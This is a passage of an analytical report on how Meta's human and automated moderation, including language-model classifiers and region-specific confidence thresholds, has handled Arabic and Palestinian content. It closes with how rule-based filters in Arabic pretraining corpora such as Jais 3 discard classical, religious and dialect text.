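BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part, said it would study the feasibility of six, and declined one, which was to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. It said that publishing its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. By then it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, which addressed the clearest difference between its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew.

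BSR had also asked Meta to consider building an Arabic classifier for specific dialects. Meta (2023) marked this recommendation as complete after deciding to add software that identifies a post's dialect. This can help send a Palestinian post to someone who understands it, but it does not determine whether the post breaks a rule, so a classifier that makes errors on Palestinian Arabic could keep making them.

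Meta (2025) reports that it launched a system to send posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect only in November 2024, three and a half years after the war. If the system works, it should improve both moderation decisions and the labels that Meta collects for future classifiers. Meta said it expected fewer errors, but it reported no measured results.

Some of the rules changed too. Meta (2024) replaced its ban on "praise" of listed groups and people with a ban on "glorification", because critics had said the old definition was too broad. It also allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights.

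BSR had also recommended checking how accurately Meta's reviewers and automated systems enforced its dangerous-organisations policy in Arabic. Meta replied in 2023 that this was "something we already do", but did not publish a result. In 2025 Meta dropped a plan to track hate speech by targeted group, so outsiders cannot use that data to check whether it has become better at finding antisemitic or anti-Arab posts.

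Meta's final update lists 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that Meta says it was already following when it responded in 2022. But *Israel and Palestine*, a statement by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, says that two years after BSR's review Meta was still over-moderating content about Palestine, while inflammatory speech in Hebrew was "running rampant". A company can carry out a recommendation without reducing its errors, so Meta's count does not refute this complaint.

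### Whose judgement counts as correct

Measuring errors requires deciding what the right answers are. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab readers to judge 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted. About 82% of the posts concerned the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Half of those, or 41% of all the posts, dealt with Palestinian armed and political groups or their leading figures.

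The researchers hired 106 annotators from several Arab countries through a crowdsourcing website, and ten people judged each post. The annotators did not know that the posts came from Facebook or that Facebook had deleted them. They read short definitions of Facebook's rules, translated into Arabic, and marked any rule that the post broke. They also gave their opinion on whether the post should be removed. To check that the annotators were paying attention, the researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and excluded anyone who got fewer than 80% of them right.

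| | Breaks a Facebook rule | Should be removed, in the annotator's own opinion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all 4,480 judgements saying yes | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Share of all 4,480 judgements saying no | 59.4% | 71.2% |
| Posts where at least seven of ten said yes | 147 | 72 |
| Posts where at least seven of ten said no | 236 | 278 |
| Posts where all ten said yes | 44 | 6 |
| Posts where all ten said no | 125 | 155 |

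By this standard, Facebook had wrongly deleted more than half of the posts. The annotators often said that a post broke a rule but should stay up, so they were not simply answering according to their own views. They also mostly agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including insults aimed at Jews, Indians and Arab atheists. They disagreed with Facebook mainly about posts that supported Palestinians or Palestinian armed groups.

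Many of those disagreements may have been about who counts as a terrorist. One deleted post asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and none of the ten annotators thought it should be removed. Arabic speakers ordinarily say "May God have mercy on him" about the dead. The definition the annotators read prohibited support for people "engaged in terrorist activity" but did not name anyone, while Meta works from a list of names. A careful reader who does not consider Hamas a terrorist group could apply the written rule and still disagree with Meta.

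Other deletions are harder to defend under any reading of the rules. One post said that an ignorant Muslim woman means an ignorant nation, and urged people to seek knowledge. Magdy and colleagues read it as support for women's education and suggest that an algorithm may have mistaken it for hate speech against women. They do not know whether software or a person removed this or any of the other posts, so the study is weak evidence about classifiers.

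How the researchers found the posts matters even more. On 23 May 2021, days after the ceasefire, one of them shared a form on a personal Facebook account with about 10,000 mostly Arab followers. Others shared it more than 1,300 times, and it received 588 responses within two weeks. The researchers discarded responses that only described a post or lacked details, which left 448. People who thought Facebook had treated them unfairly were more likely to respond, and 93% of the participants called Facebook "highly biased". The sample therefore probably contains a larger share of wrongly deleted posts than Facebook's deletions as a whole.

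The study concerns precision, the share of Facebook's removals that were justified, but only in a self-selected sample. It gives no false positive rate because it includes no posts that Facebook left up. It also can't test BSR's suspicion about Palestinian Arabic, because only 4% of the responses came from Palestine and 44% from Egypt.

The researchers could not compare the submitted text with Facebook's records, so they published ten randomly chosen posts from a new account. Facebook banned the account the next day. This suggests that Facebook's systems flagged at least some of the posts, but a new account that publishes ten contentious posts might also look suspicious for other reasons.

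Facebook's appeals process gives a very different error rate for the same posts. About 300 of the 448 submissions involved an appeal. Facebook lifted the account restriction in only 16 of those cases and refused or ignored the other appeals. An auditor who counted only successful appeals as errors would conclude that Facebook had been right in nearly every case.

FanarGuard (2025), a filter for the output of Arabic and English language models, scores text for respect for Arab and Islamic norms as well as for safety. This might protect religious advice that a filter built on American examples would flag, but it could also penalise text that Facebook's rules allow, such as mockery of religion. The Instagram account that tried to reclaim *zamel* could score badly even if the filter interpreted every word correctly. A developer who adopts the filter is choosing which values to enforce, and more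 accurate processing of Arabic would not settle that choice.

"Arab norms" are also not a single standard. ArMIS, a dataset of tweets, keeps the separate labels of three annotators who differ in gender and in how religious they say they are. According to Bazaid and Zubiaga, the annotators' judgements of misogyny differed systematically. A classifier trained on the average of such labels may not match any of the three annotators' judgements well.

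### Whether language models avoid these errors

A large language model can act as a classifier without any labelled examples. A developer writes the rule in a prompt, adds a comment and asks whether the comment breaks the rule. Since the model was trained on a great deal of Arabic, it may recognize expressions that a moderator from another region does not. But its answers also reflect attitudes from its training, and the developer may not know what those attitudes are.

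Bazaid and Zubiaga compared this approach with the older one. They trained two Arabic encoders, smaller models commonly used as classifiers, on their annotators' labels. They also prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and four language models designed for Arabic, giving each prompted model the definition of sexism that the annotators had used.

GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better overall. On a test set of 1,347 comments from all three dialects, it had a macro-F1 score of 0.80, and the better encoder scored 0.77. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each of the two labels and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on how the researchers combined repeated runs.

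GPT-5.6 Terra and the encoders had similar overall scores but tended to make opposite kinds of error. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 93% of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist, compared with about 80% for the encoders. But it also flagged 18–23% of the comments that no annotator considered sexist, compared with 12–14% for the encoders. A platform that switched from an encoder to GPT-5.6 Terra would catch more sexism but also remove more acceptable speech.

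One researcher read 89 false positives that GPT-5.6 Terra produced both with and without examples in its prompt, and that both encoders had judged correctly. Of these, 35 were religious or modesty prescriptions, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three annotators had considered 23 of those 35 acceptable. Another 22 false positives were neutral arguments about gender roles, money or law, and 12 were attacks on one particular woman.

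This is the most direct evidence so far that a recent language model can mistake ordinary Arabic religious speech for abuse. It does not give the false positive rate for such speech, because the researcher coded only mistakes and did not count the religious comments that GPT-5.6 Terra judged correctly. No second person checked the categories. The choice of comments also favoured the encoders, because the researchers had trained them on these annotators' labels and then selected comments that the encoders got right.

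Bazaid and Zubiaga say that their data cannot show whether GPT-5.6 Terra is biased against religious content or reflects a different view of gender norms. The annotators did label some comments that policed women's modesty as sexist, but their threshold differed from the model's. Three people aged between 20 and 31 cannot represent a whole country, so other Saudis, Egyptians and Moroccans might agree with the model.

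A clearer definition of sexism helped somewhat. With a gender-neutral definition, GPT-5.6 Terra produced more false positives, including many comments that criticised men. The annotators' definition, which covers only sexism against women, nearly eliminated the complaints about men among the 89 comments, but the religious ones remained. The prompt left out the borderline examples in the annotators' instructions, and including them might have reduced these errors further.

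The Arabic-centred models did worse, flagging between 27% and 52% of the comments that no annotator considered sexist. Fanar flagged more than twice as many Egyptian comments as the majority of annotators did. These models are fairly small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so training on Arabic may not be what made them worse. Still, a developer can't assume that a model made for Arabic will recognise acceptable Arabic speech.

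Nearly all the models, including the Arabic-centred ones, performed better with English instructions. English prompts scored higher in 34 of 40 comparisons, with the largest advantage on Egyptian comments. When given the standard English prompt with examples, all five language models scored lowest on Egyptian Arabic. Neither a harder mix of comments in the Egyptian test set nor heavier use of dialect explained most of the gap. The models might know Egyptian Arabic less well, or the Egyptian annotators might have had a different idea of sexism.

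### Meta's move to language models

These results matter more now that platforms are giving language models decisions that people used to make. In March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would deploy its newer AI systems over the next few years. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would rely less on outside moderators and was testing tools built on large language models.

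Meta has already replaced about half of its requests for human review with language models, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

The Decoder reports that Meta trains these models on human reviewers' past decisions. If those decisions include the misunderstandings that BSR suspected, the new models could repeat them. They might also correct some, because they are trained on more language than an older classifier that learned only from the labels. This depends on which decisions Meta uses and whether it removes the bad ones. Decisions made since Meta began routing posts by dialect might be more reliable than those from 2021.

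Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Models with similar overall scores can make opposite mistakes, so an audit of Gemini on Arabic would not show how Muse Spark behaves.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta's statement that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. In the statement, Meta does not give separate results for different languages or explain what counts as a mistake.

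An average like this can hide a serious decline in accuracy in one language. Suppose human moderators make 100,000 decisions, 5,000 of them on Arabic posts, and get 10% wrong in every language. They make 10,000 mistakes, 500 of them in Arabic. Suppose an AI system then doubles the Arabic mistakes to 1,000 but cuts those in other languages from 9,500 to 7,700. The total still falls by 13%, to 8,700.

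Before deploying a model, Meta checks its decisions against those of the company's most experienced reviewers, which are treated as the correct answers. These reviewers probably make fewer careless errors than others, but experience with the rules does not guarantee knowledge of a dialect. If an experienced reviewer and the model misread a Palestinian post in the same way, the comparison would count the model's decision as correct.

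Some Meta employees dispute the company's account. Harrison Dupré reports that they told *The Guardian* the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected, because job cuts have left some teams with half or two-thirds of their former staff. Employees can see problems that outsiders can't, but they may notice failures more readily than successes, and some have an interest in keeping human moderators. Their published remarks do not single out Arabic.

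Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, counted 210 account removals on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase fits the employees' complaints, but more people may have reported removals to the group, and some of the accounts may have broken the rules.

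An error rate for Arabic would help settle the question. Meta has not given one in its updates on BSR's recommendations, its March announcement or its statement about the 13% improvement. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board expects language models to help with languages that have little training data, but warns of bias and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. The Board wants Meta to release data that would allow accurate assessments of the new systems. It has had early access to Meta's system for its own research, but that access is confidential.

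## Confidence thresholds and the share of flags that are wrong

Even if Meta published an error rate for Arabic, readers would need to know which threshold it applied to. Meta can hide more or fewer comments by moving the threshold, without retraining the classifier or rewriting a rule.

### One score, several thresholds

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 comments, 500 of which break the rules. Suppose also that its scores are accurate, so that about 30% of the comments with a score near 30% really are violations. Three thresholds might then give these results:

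| Threshold | Violations hidden | Violations missed | Acceptable comments hidden | Share of hidden comments that are acceptable |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 180 | 320 | 20 | 10% |
| 40% | 300 | 200 | 100 | 25% |
| 25% | 380 | 120 | 270 | 42% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 40% catches 120 more violations and hides 80 more acceptable comments. Lowering it from 40% to 25% catches only 80 more violations and hides 170 more acceptable comments. The ratio of violations caught to acceptable comments hidden falls because each reduction flags comments that are less likely to be violations.

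A threshold also implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. If a comment's score is exactly *t*, hiding it and leaving it up are equally good choices when

*t* × (harm of leaving up a violation) = (1 − *t*) × (harm of hiding an acceptable comment)

An 80% threshold therefore makes sense if hiding an acceptable comment is four times as bad as leaving up a violation. A 40% threshold makes sense if leaving up a violation is 1.5 times as bad as hiding an acceptable comment, and a 25% threshold makes sense if it is three times as bad.

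### The cuts of October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, comments on Instagram rose five- to tenfold in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Meta's systems normally acted on a comment only when their confidence that it was hostile reached 80%. Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in parts of the Middle East, which the Middle East Institute lists as Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories. Hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta cut the threshold there to 25%.

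Meta told the *Journal* that more of the comments from Palestinians broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. Muslim employees objected in an internal forum. "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment," one wrote, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a page by one of the *Journal* reporters. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* describes leaked messages in which an engineer also worried about "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the change to the BBC and called it a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content".

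Meta and its critics could both appeal to equality. Meta wanted its filters to achieve similar results in each place, but its settings left up a comment with a score of 30% if it came from Lebanon and hid it if it came from the West Bank. When violations are more common in one place than another, a platform generally cannot leave the same amount of abuse visible in both and also treat identical comments the same way.

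There is a statistical argument for Meta's decision. A score that was accurate in peacetime is too low during a surge of abuse, because any given comment is more likely to be a violation. Suppose violations rose from 1% of comments to 5%, while violations and acceptable comments each looked much as they had before. A comment scored at 25% would then have about a 63% chance of being a violation.

However, acceptable comments also change in a war. People mourn the dead, name armed groups and describe killings, so their comments look more like the violations in the training data. The *Journal* also reported that Meta's tools performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic, as BSR had suspected in 2022, so a score of 25% may be unreliable in that dialect. Without the violation rates and test results for each place, outsiders cannot tell whether the lower threshold was justified.

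Some of the comments that Instagram hid in those weeks look harmless. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* describes comments that Instagram moved to the bottom of the page, where readers had to click to see them. One consisted of flags and coloured hearts under a video of a demonstration in Jordan. Meta said it had no special rule for the Palestinian flag but hid it in "offensive" contexts, such as comments that celebrated or mocked someone's death. Nobody has shown that the lower thresholds caused these decisions.

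The cut to 40% also covered Israel, but it may have done little about abuse in Hebrew. The Intercept quotes the *Journal*'s finding that Meta had not been using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments, because it lacked the data to make the classifier work properly. Lowering the threshold therefore had no effect on those comments, and the gap BSR had reported between Arabic and Hebrew remained there.

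### How long the lower thresholds lasted

Meta also lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for graphic content, hate speech, incitement and bullying, according to the Oversight Board. The Board's decision about the video from Al-Shifa Hospital explains that the lower threshold for graphic content applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. This change made Meta less likely to miss violations while human reviewers were stretched, but more likely to remove acceptable posts about the war.

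To limit the damage, Meta stopped giving strikes for automatic removals based on its banks of known videos. The Board thought this helped but did not do enough to protect people documenting human-rights abuses.

Meta's classifiers might have removed the hospital video even under the old, higher threshold, since their confidence was high enough to reject the user's appeal as well. The Board also noted that Meta's automated systems did not seem able to put a warning screen on graphic footage shared to condemn violence, and a higher threshold would not fix that.

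On 11 December 2023, Meta had still not restored the thresholds. Its progress report on BSR's recommendations, which covers the year to June 2024, does not mention the thresholds. In December 2024, Meta told the BBC that it had reversed the policy changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when. The lower removal thresholds therefore lasted at least about two months, and possibly much longer.

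In its opinion on *shaheed*, the Board asked Meta to explain how it decides which scores lead to removal, human review or no action. Meta marked this recommendation as complete in its report for the second half of 2024. The Board asked only about the process, so Meta could comply without publishing the thresholds.

### The 77% figure

The best-known error figure for Arabic moderation comes from an internal Facebook document from December 2020, which Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, disclosed in 2021. According to WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, the document says that algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time. A Facebook spokesperson told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that the company had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

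*Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story on the same leak published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, attributes the 77% to human moderators instead. Many of them worked in Casablanca and had to judge dialects they did not know well. Both stories paraphrase the document, so it is unclear whose mistakes the figure covers.

The stories also don't make clear what the 77% is a share of. The Associated Press wording suggests that moderators flagged 77% of all inoffensive posts. Flagging that many inoffensive posts in Arabic, Facebook's third most common language, would have made the service almost unusable. It is more likely that 77% of the flagged posts were acceptable, which would make precision 23%.

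A classifier can be wrong in 77% of its flags while leaving 97.3% of acceptable posts alone. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 posts are violations, and a classifier has 80% recall and a false positive rate of 2.7%. It correctly flags 8,000 of the 10,000 violations and wrongly flags 26,730 of the 990,000 acceptable posts, so 77% of its 34,730 flags are wrong. Not every wrong flag has to lead to a removal, because a platform can send flagged posts to a person.

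These inputs are hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Violations among 1,000,000 posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 800 | 26,973 | 97% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 26,730 | 77% |
| 10% | 80,000 | 24,300 | 23% |

The classifier and the threshold are the same in every row. Terrorist content is rare, so even a fairly good detector will produce many wrong flags. At a base rate of 1%, flipping a coin for each post would flag half of all posts, and 99% of those flags would be wrong, which is a higher share than the 77% that WIRED calls "worse than a coin flip".

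But if Facebook removed posts based on these flags alone, more than three of every four people affected would have done nothing wrong. A company with a detector this imprecise has good reason to have someone who knows the dialect check each flag before acting on it.

Another figure from the leak, a 90% error rate, describes moderation of one person's posts rather than Egyptian Arabic as a whole. The Associated Press reports that moderators wrongly flagged a set of Egyptian content 90% of the time, and WIRED explains that the set consisted of posts by Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of BBC Arabic. Facebook had stopped him from livestreaming because its algorithms and moderators had treated his old post criticising a conservative Muslim cleric as promoting terrorism. An internal investigation then found that moderators had been wrong about 90% of the posts it examined.

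### What appeals and complaints can show

According to the Associated Press, Facebook's documents also say that it had erred in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that people appealed. WIRED reports a similar figure, but only for advertisers' disabled accounts. The two figures may come from different passages, or one outlet may have misread the document.

Neither figure is an error rate for all removals, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have done nothing wrong. Suppose Facebook removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. 500 of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and so do 500 of the 9,000 whose posts broke the rules. If Facebook decides every appeal correctly, half of the appeals succeed, even though only 10% of the removals were mistakes.

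Appeals can also hide errors, and in this example 500 of the mistakes are never discovered. Facebook may also reject valid appeals, as the study by Magdy and colleagues suggests, particularly if the second reviewer misreads a dialect the same way the first did.

Similar problems affect the largest collection of complaints about Palestinian content. *The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026) analyses 3,520 cases that users reported to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, between 2021 and 2025. Meta reversed its decision in 926 of them after 7amleh intervened. Meta acknowledged 14 wrongful removals in the cases from before 7 October 2023 and 248 in the cases from after that date. Cristiano concludes that Meta's moderation became less accurate during the war.

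That would fit the lower thresholds, but Meta may also have become more willing to admit mistakes. 7amleh belongs to a programme that gives selected organisations a direct channel to Meta, and at the end of 2023 Meta reviewed such channels and began trying to make them more efficient. The report's figures are also hard to reconcile, because elsewhere it lists 17 restored cases before 7 October and 330 after, far fewer than 926.

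Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) is better evidence of the kinds of restrictions people faced than of how often they faced them. In October 2023 the organisation asked in English, Arabic and Hebrew for examples of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. Its researchers checked 1,285 reports and excluded those that lacked evidence or might amount to incitement. Of the remaining 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

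These numbers cannot measure how much more often Meta restricts one side, and Human Rights Watch warns against reading them that way. People chose whether to respond, and those who follow a human-rights organisation may not be typical. Most of the content was in English, so the cases are also weak evidence about Arabic classifiers. Some of the restrictions may have been correct under Meta's rules, because Human Rights Watch judged whether the speech deserved protection and considered the rules too broad.

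The cases show that a count of deleted posts would miss many of the restrictions users faced. Some users lost their accounts, and some could not comment or share for up to three months. Others could not follow people or broadcast live, or saw their audience shrink without notice. Each of these problems occurred at least 100 times. In more than 300 cases, users provided evidence that they had been unable to appeal, so those restrictions would be missing from any statistic based on appeals.

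Reduced visibility is hard to prove from a single account, so the BBC compared groups of news outlets on Facebook. In the year after 7 October 2023, engagement (reactions, comments and shares) fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian outlets. It rose by 37% for 20 Israeli outlets and by nearly 100% for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. A general problem with Arabic would not explain the Palestinian outlets' decline, since engagement rose for the other Arabic-language outlets. Region-specific thresholds might explain part of it, but so might internet blackouts in Gaza. Meta said that pages posting exclusively about the war were more likely to lose engagement.

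### Arabic content the systems missed

Facebook also left up a lot of Arabic content that broke its rules. The Associated Press reported that, in the leaked documents, Iraq had the region's highest volume of reported hate speech, yet reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi dialect was "close to non-existent". According to a document quoted by WIRED, staff "barely have enough content to train and maintain the Arabic classifier". ISD, a research group that studies extremism, helped Politico review the leaked documents. In *The Facebook Papers* (2021), ISD wrote that the documents confirmed its own finding that Facebook's AI was not properly detecting violent hate speech or terrorist content in Arabic.

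VICE's *Facebook and YouTube Are Failing to Detect Terrorist Content in Arabic* describes a public page in 2019 with more than 137,000 followers. The page had posted a link to a terrorist strategy document, and users had shared it 61 times. Facebook had said the year before that it removed 99% of "terror content" before anyone reported it. If that figure counts only content that Facebook eventually removed, it could be true even if recall were low, because it would leave out posts that neither the software nor any user noticed.

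The problem continued after the leak. ISD's *AI falling short in moderating extremist content on Facebook* (2022) describes networks of Al-Shabaab and Islamic State supporters that persisted on the platform, and reports that bad actors had learned to game its automated moderation. These examples all show that Facebook missed violations, but not what share it missed, because nobody had a full count of violations.

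Some users avoid detection by changing how they write. Arabic uses dots to tell many letters apart, and according to the Associated Press, people got past Instagram's hate-speech filters by writing in an old style without the dots. Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, put symbols or spaces between the letters of armed groups' names in his news reports, but Facebook still removed his page, and he had to start again for the 17th time.

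Lowering the threshold does little against such evasion. If a classifier cannot read undotted text and gives a threat a score of 2%, the threat stays up whether the threshold is 80% or 25%. But the lower threshold hides more acceptable comments written in ordinary spelling. A platform can therefore remove too much acceptable Arabic and also miss too many violations. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires a classifier that is better at distinguishing violations from acceptable text, which in Arabic means training it on correctly labelled examples from each dialect.

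### The same choice in a training corpus

A corpus builder who lowers a toxicity filter's threshold also accepts more wrong removals in order to miss less harmful text. If the million posts in the earlier example were documents, the filter would discard 26,730 of the acceptable ones, or 2.7%. A developer might reasonably consider that a minor harm, because nobody loses an account and other documents may contain much the same information.

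The harm is greater if the errors fall mainly on one kind of writing. If all 26,730 wrongly removed documents came from a group of 50,000 acceptable documents in one dialect, the filter would remove more than half of that group, while the overall false positive rate would still be 2.7%. No author would appeal, so the developer would have to look for the loss. Meta can raise a threshold again and show the comments it has hidden, but a developer who discovers the mistake after training has to restore the documents and train the model on them.

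## Rules and quality scores that discard Arabic training text

Corpus builders discard most text before they apply a toxicity filter. The *AQL-Lite* pipeline started with 885 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic web text. Cleaning and simple rules, mostly about the form of a page, cut this to 325 billion. A dialect filter then removed 50 billion, and quality scoring, safety scoring and deduplication together removed another 60 billion.

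Developers use rules about the form of a text to remove menus, spam and garbled pages. These rules do not target any opinion, religion or region, but they depend on assumptions about normal text, such as how long its words are and where its sentences end. A good deal of religious and dialectal Arabic does not fit those assumptions.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Jais 3*, published in November 2026. It compares how much text the developers' filter removed from each of several sources before and after they corrected its default settings.

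### Deciding which pages are Arabic

A language identifier guesses a page's language and gives a confidence score. mC4 includes only pages that scored above 0.7, whatever the language. *FineWeb2* sets a separate threshold for each language, equal to the median score for that language minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. The Arabic threshold is 0.88, which removes about 5% of the pages.

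To check the thresholds, the developers trained small models on 30 billion tokens each. The Arabic model trained with no threshold averaged 14.9% on a set of benchmarks, after an adjustment for guessing. The average was 15.4% at a threshold of 0.883, 16.1% at 0.9 and 15.2% at 0.968. Raising the threshold from 0.883 to 0.9 removed only another 0.4% of the pages, so much of the difference between those two scores may be due to chance. The developers also acknowledge that their benchmarks do not measure diversity. If the discarded pages included many forum threads that mix dialect with French, the loss would probably not show up in the scores.

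*AQL-Lite* removed dialect on purpose to build a model for Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). It trained a classifier on 70,000 labelled samples to distinguish MSA from dialect, and kept only the documents classified as MSA. This removed 15.4% of the tokens that had passed the earlier rules. The paper warns that the corpus underrepresents dialects and that nobody should assume the model handles them well.

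Excluding dialect was a policy, but the classifier can still misapply it. It agreed with the labels on 99.96% of the test samples. The developers suspect this figure is too good, partly because the test set may contain near-copies of the training samples. They have not yet tested the classifier on other dialect data. Some of the 50 billion discarded tokens could therefore be formal Arabic, such as news reports that quote people speaking dialect.

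### How simple rules reject classical and religious text

A hadith might begin *ḥaddathanā Mālik ʿan Nāfiʿ ʿan Ibn ʿUmar*, "Malik narrated to us from Nafi, from Ibn Umar". In Arabic script, these seven words average about 3.3 letters. The *Jais 3* filter originally rejected documents that averaged fewer than 3.5 letters per word, which removed 19.7% of a set of classical and religious prose. When the developers lowered the limit to 3.2, the rule removed none of it.

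The likely reason is that such prose has many short words, such as *ʿan* ("from") and *qāla* ("he said"). The filter also separates clitics before measuring word length, so it counts *wa-qāla* ("and he said") as two words, one with one letter and one with three.

Another rule set a minimum for the share of a text's characters that are letters. It rejected 54.4% of the same prose when the minimum was 80%, and 9.6% when it was 65%. Short words may explain these rejections too. If the rule counts spaces as characters, a text that averages 3.5 letters per word can be at most about 78% letters, even without punctuation.

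Vowel marks caused a different problem. Ordinary prose contains many function words, such as "from" and "in", so a page with hardly any is often a menu or a list. The filter looked for 55 Arabic function words spelled without vowel marks, so it missed the same words in a fully vowelled hadith collection and rejected 56% of it. Stripping the marks before matching solved the problem.

The developers also had a corpus of fully vowelled texts for teaching the model to add vowel marks. A rule that set a minimum number of sentences removed 33.8% of these documents. Classical passages often run in a single line without full stops, so software finds too few sentences in them. After the developers turned off that rule and eight others, the filter removed 0.27% of the documents.

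### Losses in dialect, Arabizi, news and Wikipedia

With its default settings, the *Jais 3* filter removed every document in a corpus of Arabizi. Its rules on Arabic characters, function words and the share of letters caused the removals. After the developers turned off all three rules, the filter removed 4.6% of the documents.

The filter removed 12% of the documents in a corpus of dialect conversations. Some of the removed documents were about medicines or scientific research. Such texts have a fixed structure and repeat phrases, which repetition rules treat as a sign of spam. Correcting the bad-word list that matched inside *zabūn* ("customer") recovered 76.4% of the dialect documents that the list had removed. With the corrected list and nine rules turned off, the filter kept 99.2% of the corpus.

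The developers produced the Arabizi from English web text, and language models translated the dialect conversations from English, so neither corpus is a sample of what people write online. Each dialect record also includes the English original. Real forum posts have less regular spelling and more unfinished sentences, so the same rules might remove more or less than 12% of them.

A fault in a rule against "shouting" removed 22.4% of one news source. The rule checks what share of the letters are capitals, but it counted only letters that can be upper or lower case, which leaves out all Arabic letters. If an Arabic paragraph of 300 letters mentions OPEC in Latin letters, the rule counts only those four, so the paragraph scores 100% and is rejected. With the Arabic letters included, the score would be about 1%.

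The filter would have removed 38% of Arabic Wikipedia's articles. It flagged repeated category lines and misclassified the Latin titles of cited works as shouting. A rule meant to catch notices asking readers to turn on JavaScript also matched the Arabic word for JavaScript. After reading samples, the developers estimated that only about 0.2% of the removed tokens were junk, so nearly all the removals were false positives.

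Deduplication did badly on Wikipedia too. If article A resembles B, and B resembles C, the software groups all three and keeps only one, even if A and C have little in common. One such group contained 12,706 articles about Moroccan villages. The standard settings would have removed 63,485 articles, but when the developers compared articles in pairs, they found only six true duplicates.

The table compares the share of documents removed from five sources before and after the developers changed the settings.

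| Source | Default settings | After changes | Causes of the default losses |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Arabizi made from English text | 100% | 4.6% | No Arabic letters or listed function words |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 38% | 5.8% | Category lines, Latin titles, the word "JavaScript" |
| Fully vowelled texts | 33.8% | 0.27% | Passages without full stops |
| Classical texts, poetry and news | 21.3% | 4.3% | Vowel marks and a limit on document length |
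| Dialect conversations translated from English | 12% | 0.8% | Structured repetition and the bad-word list |

The developers did not apply the filter to Wikipedia in the end. The 5.8% consists of redirects, disambiguation pages, empty pages and the six duplicates.

Removing 34% of a spam-ridden website may be correct, so the developers read samples of the text their filter had rejected. In the sources where they measured both settings, the samples were "overwhelmingly valid text", including classical passages and dictionaries. This was their own judgement, and they give an error rate only for Wikipedia.

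These figures come from a team reporting on its own filter, and most concern errors it corrected before training. They show what the default settings could have removed, not what is missing from the finished models. The developers also say they quote the cases that forced a change, so the figures are probably worse than average. Other teams that used similar defaults without reading the rejected text may have lost just as much and would not know.

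The filter's effect is harder to assess for the largest source of natural Arabic in the training mixture, a collection of web pages. Even with rules written for Arabic, the filter removed 24.6% of the collection's documents. It removed about 14% of pages collected in 2023 and 2024, but between 25% and 44% of those from 2014 to 2017, which the developers describe as much noisier. They do not report the rate for dialect or religious pages in this collection. Real forum threads would also be in this collection, but how many the filter removed is unknown.

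### Choosing limits for Arabic

Other Arabic teams found that rules designed for English did not suit their data. *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a platform developed in Qatar, discusses a C4 rule that rejects a page unless it has at least three paragraphs of 200 characters or more. It includes a good Arabic article that would fail because only one of its paragraphs is that long. Arabic usually omits short vowels, so a paragraph of 200 characters contains more words than it would in English. The example shows that the rule can reject good writing, but not how often it does.

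Abbas and colleagues set their own limit for each measurement, such as the share of unique words in a document, after reading a sample of the documents. They divided the documents into ten groups by score and read 100 random documents from each group. They found, for example, that a limit of 20% unique words caught many advertisements, which tend to be repetitive.

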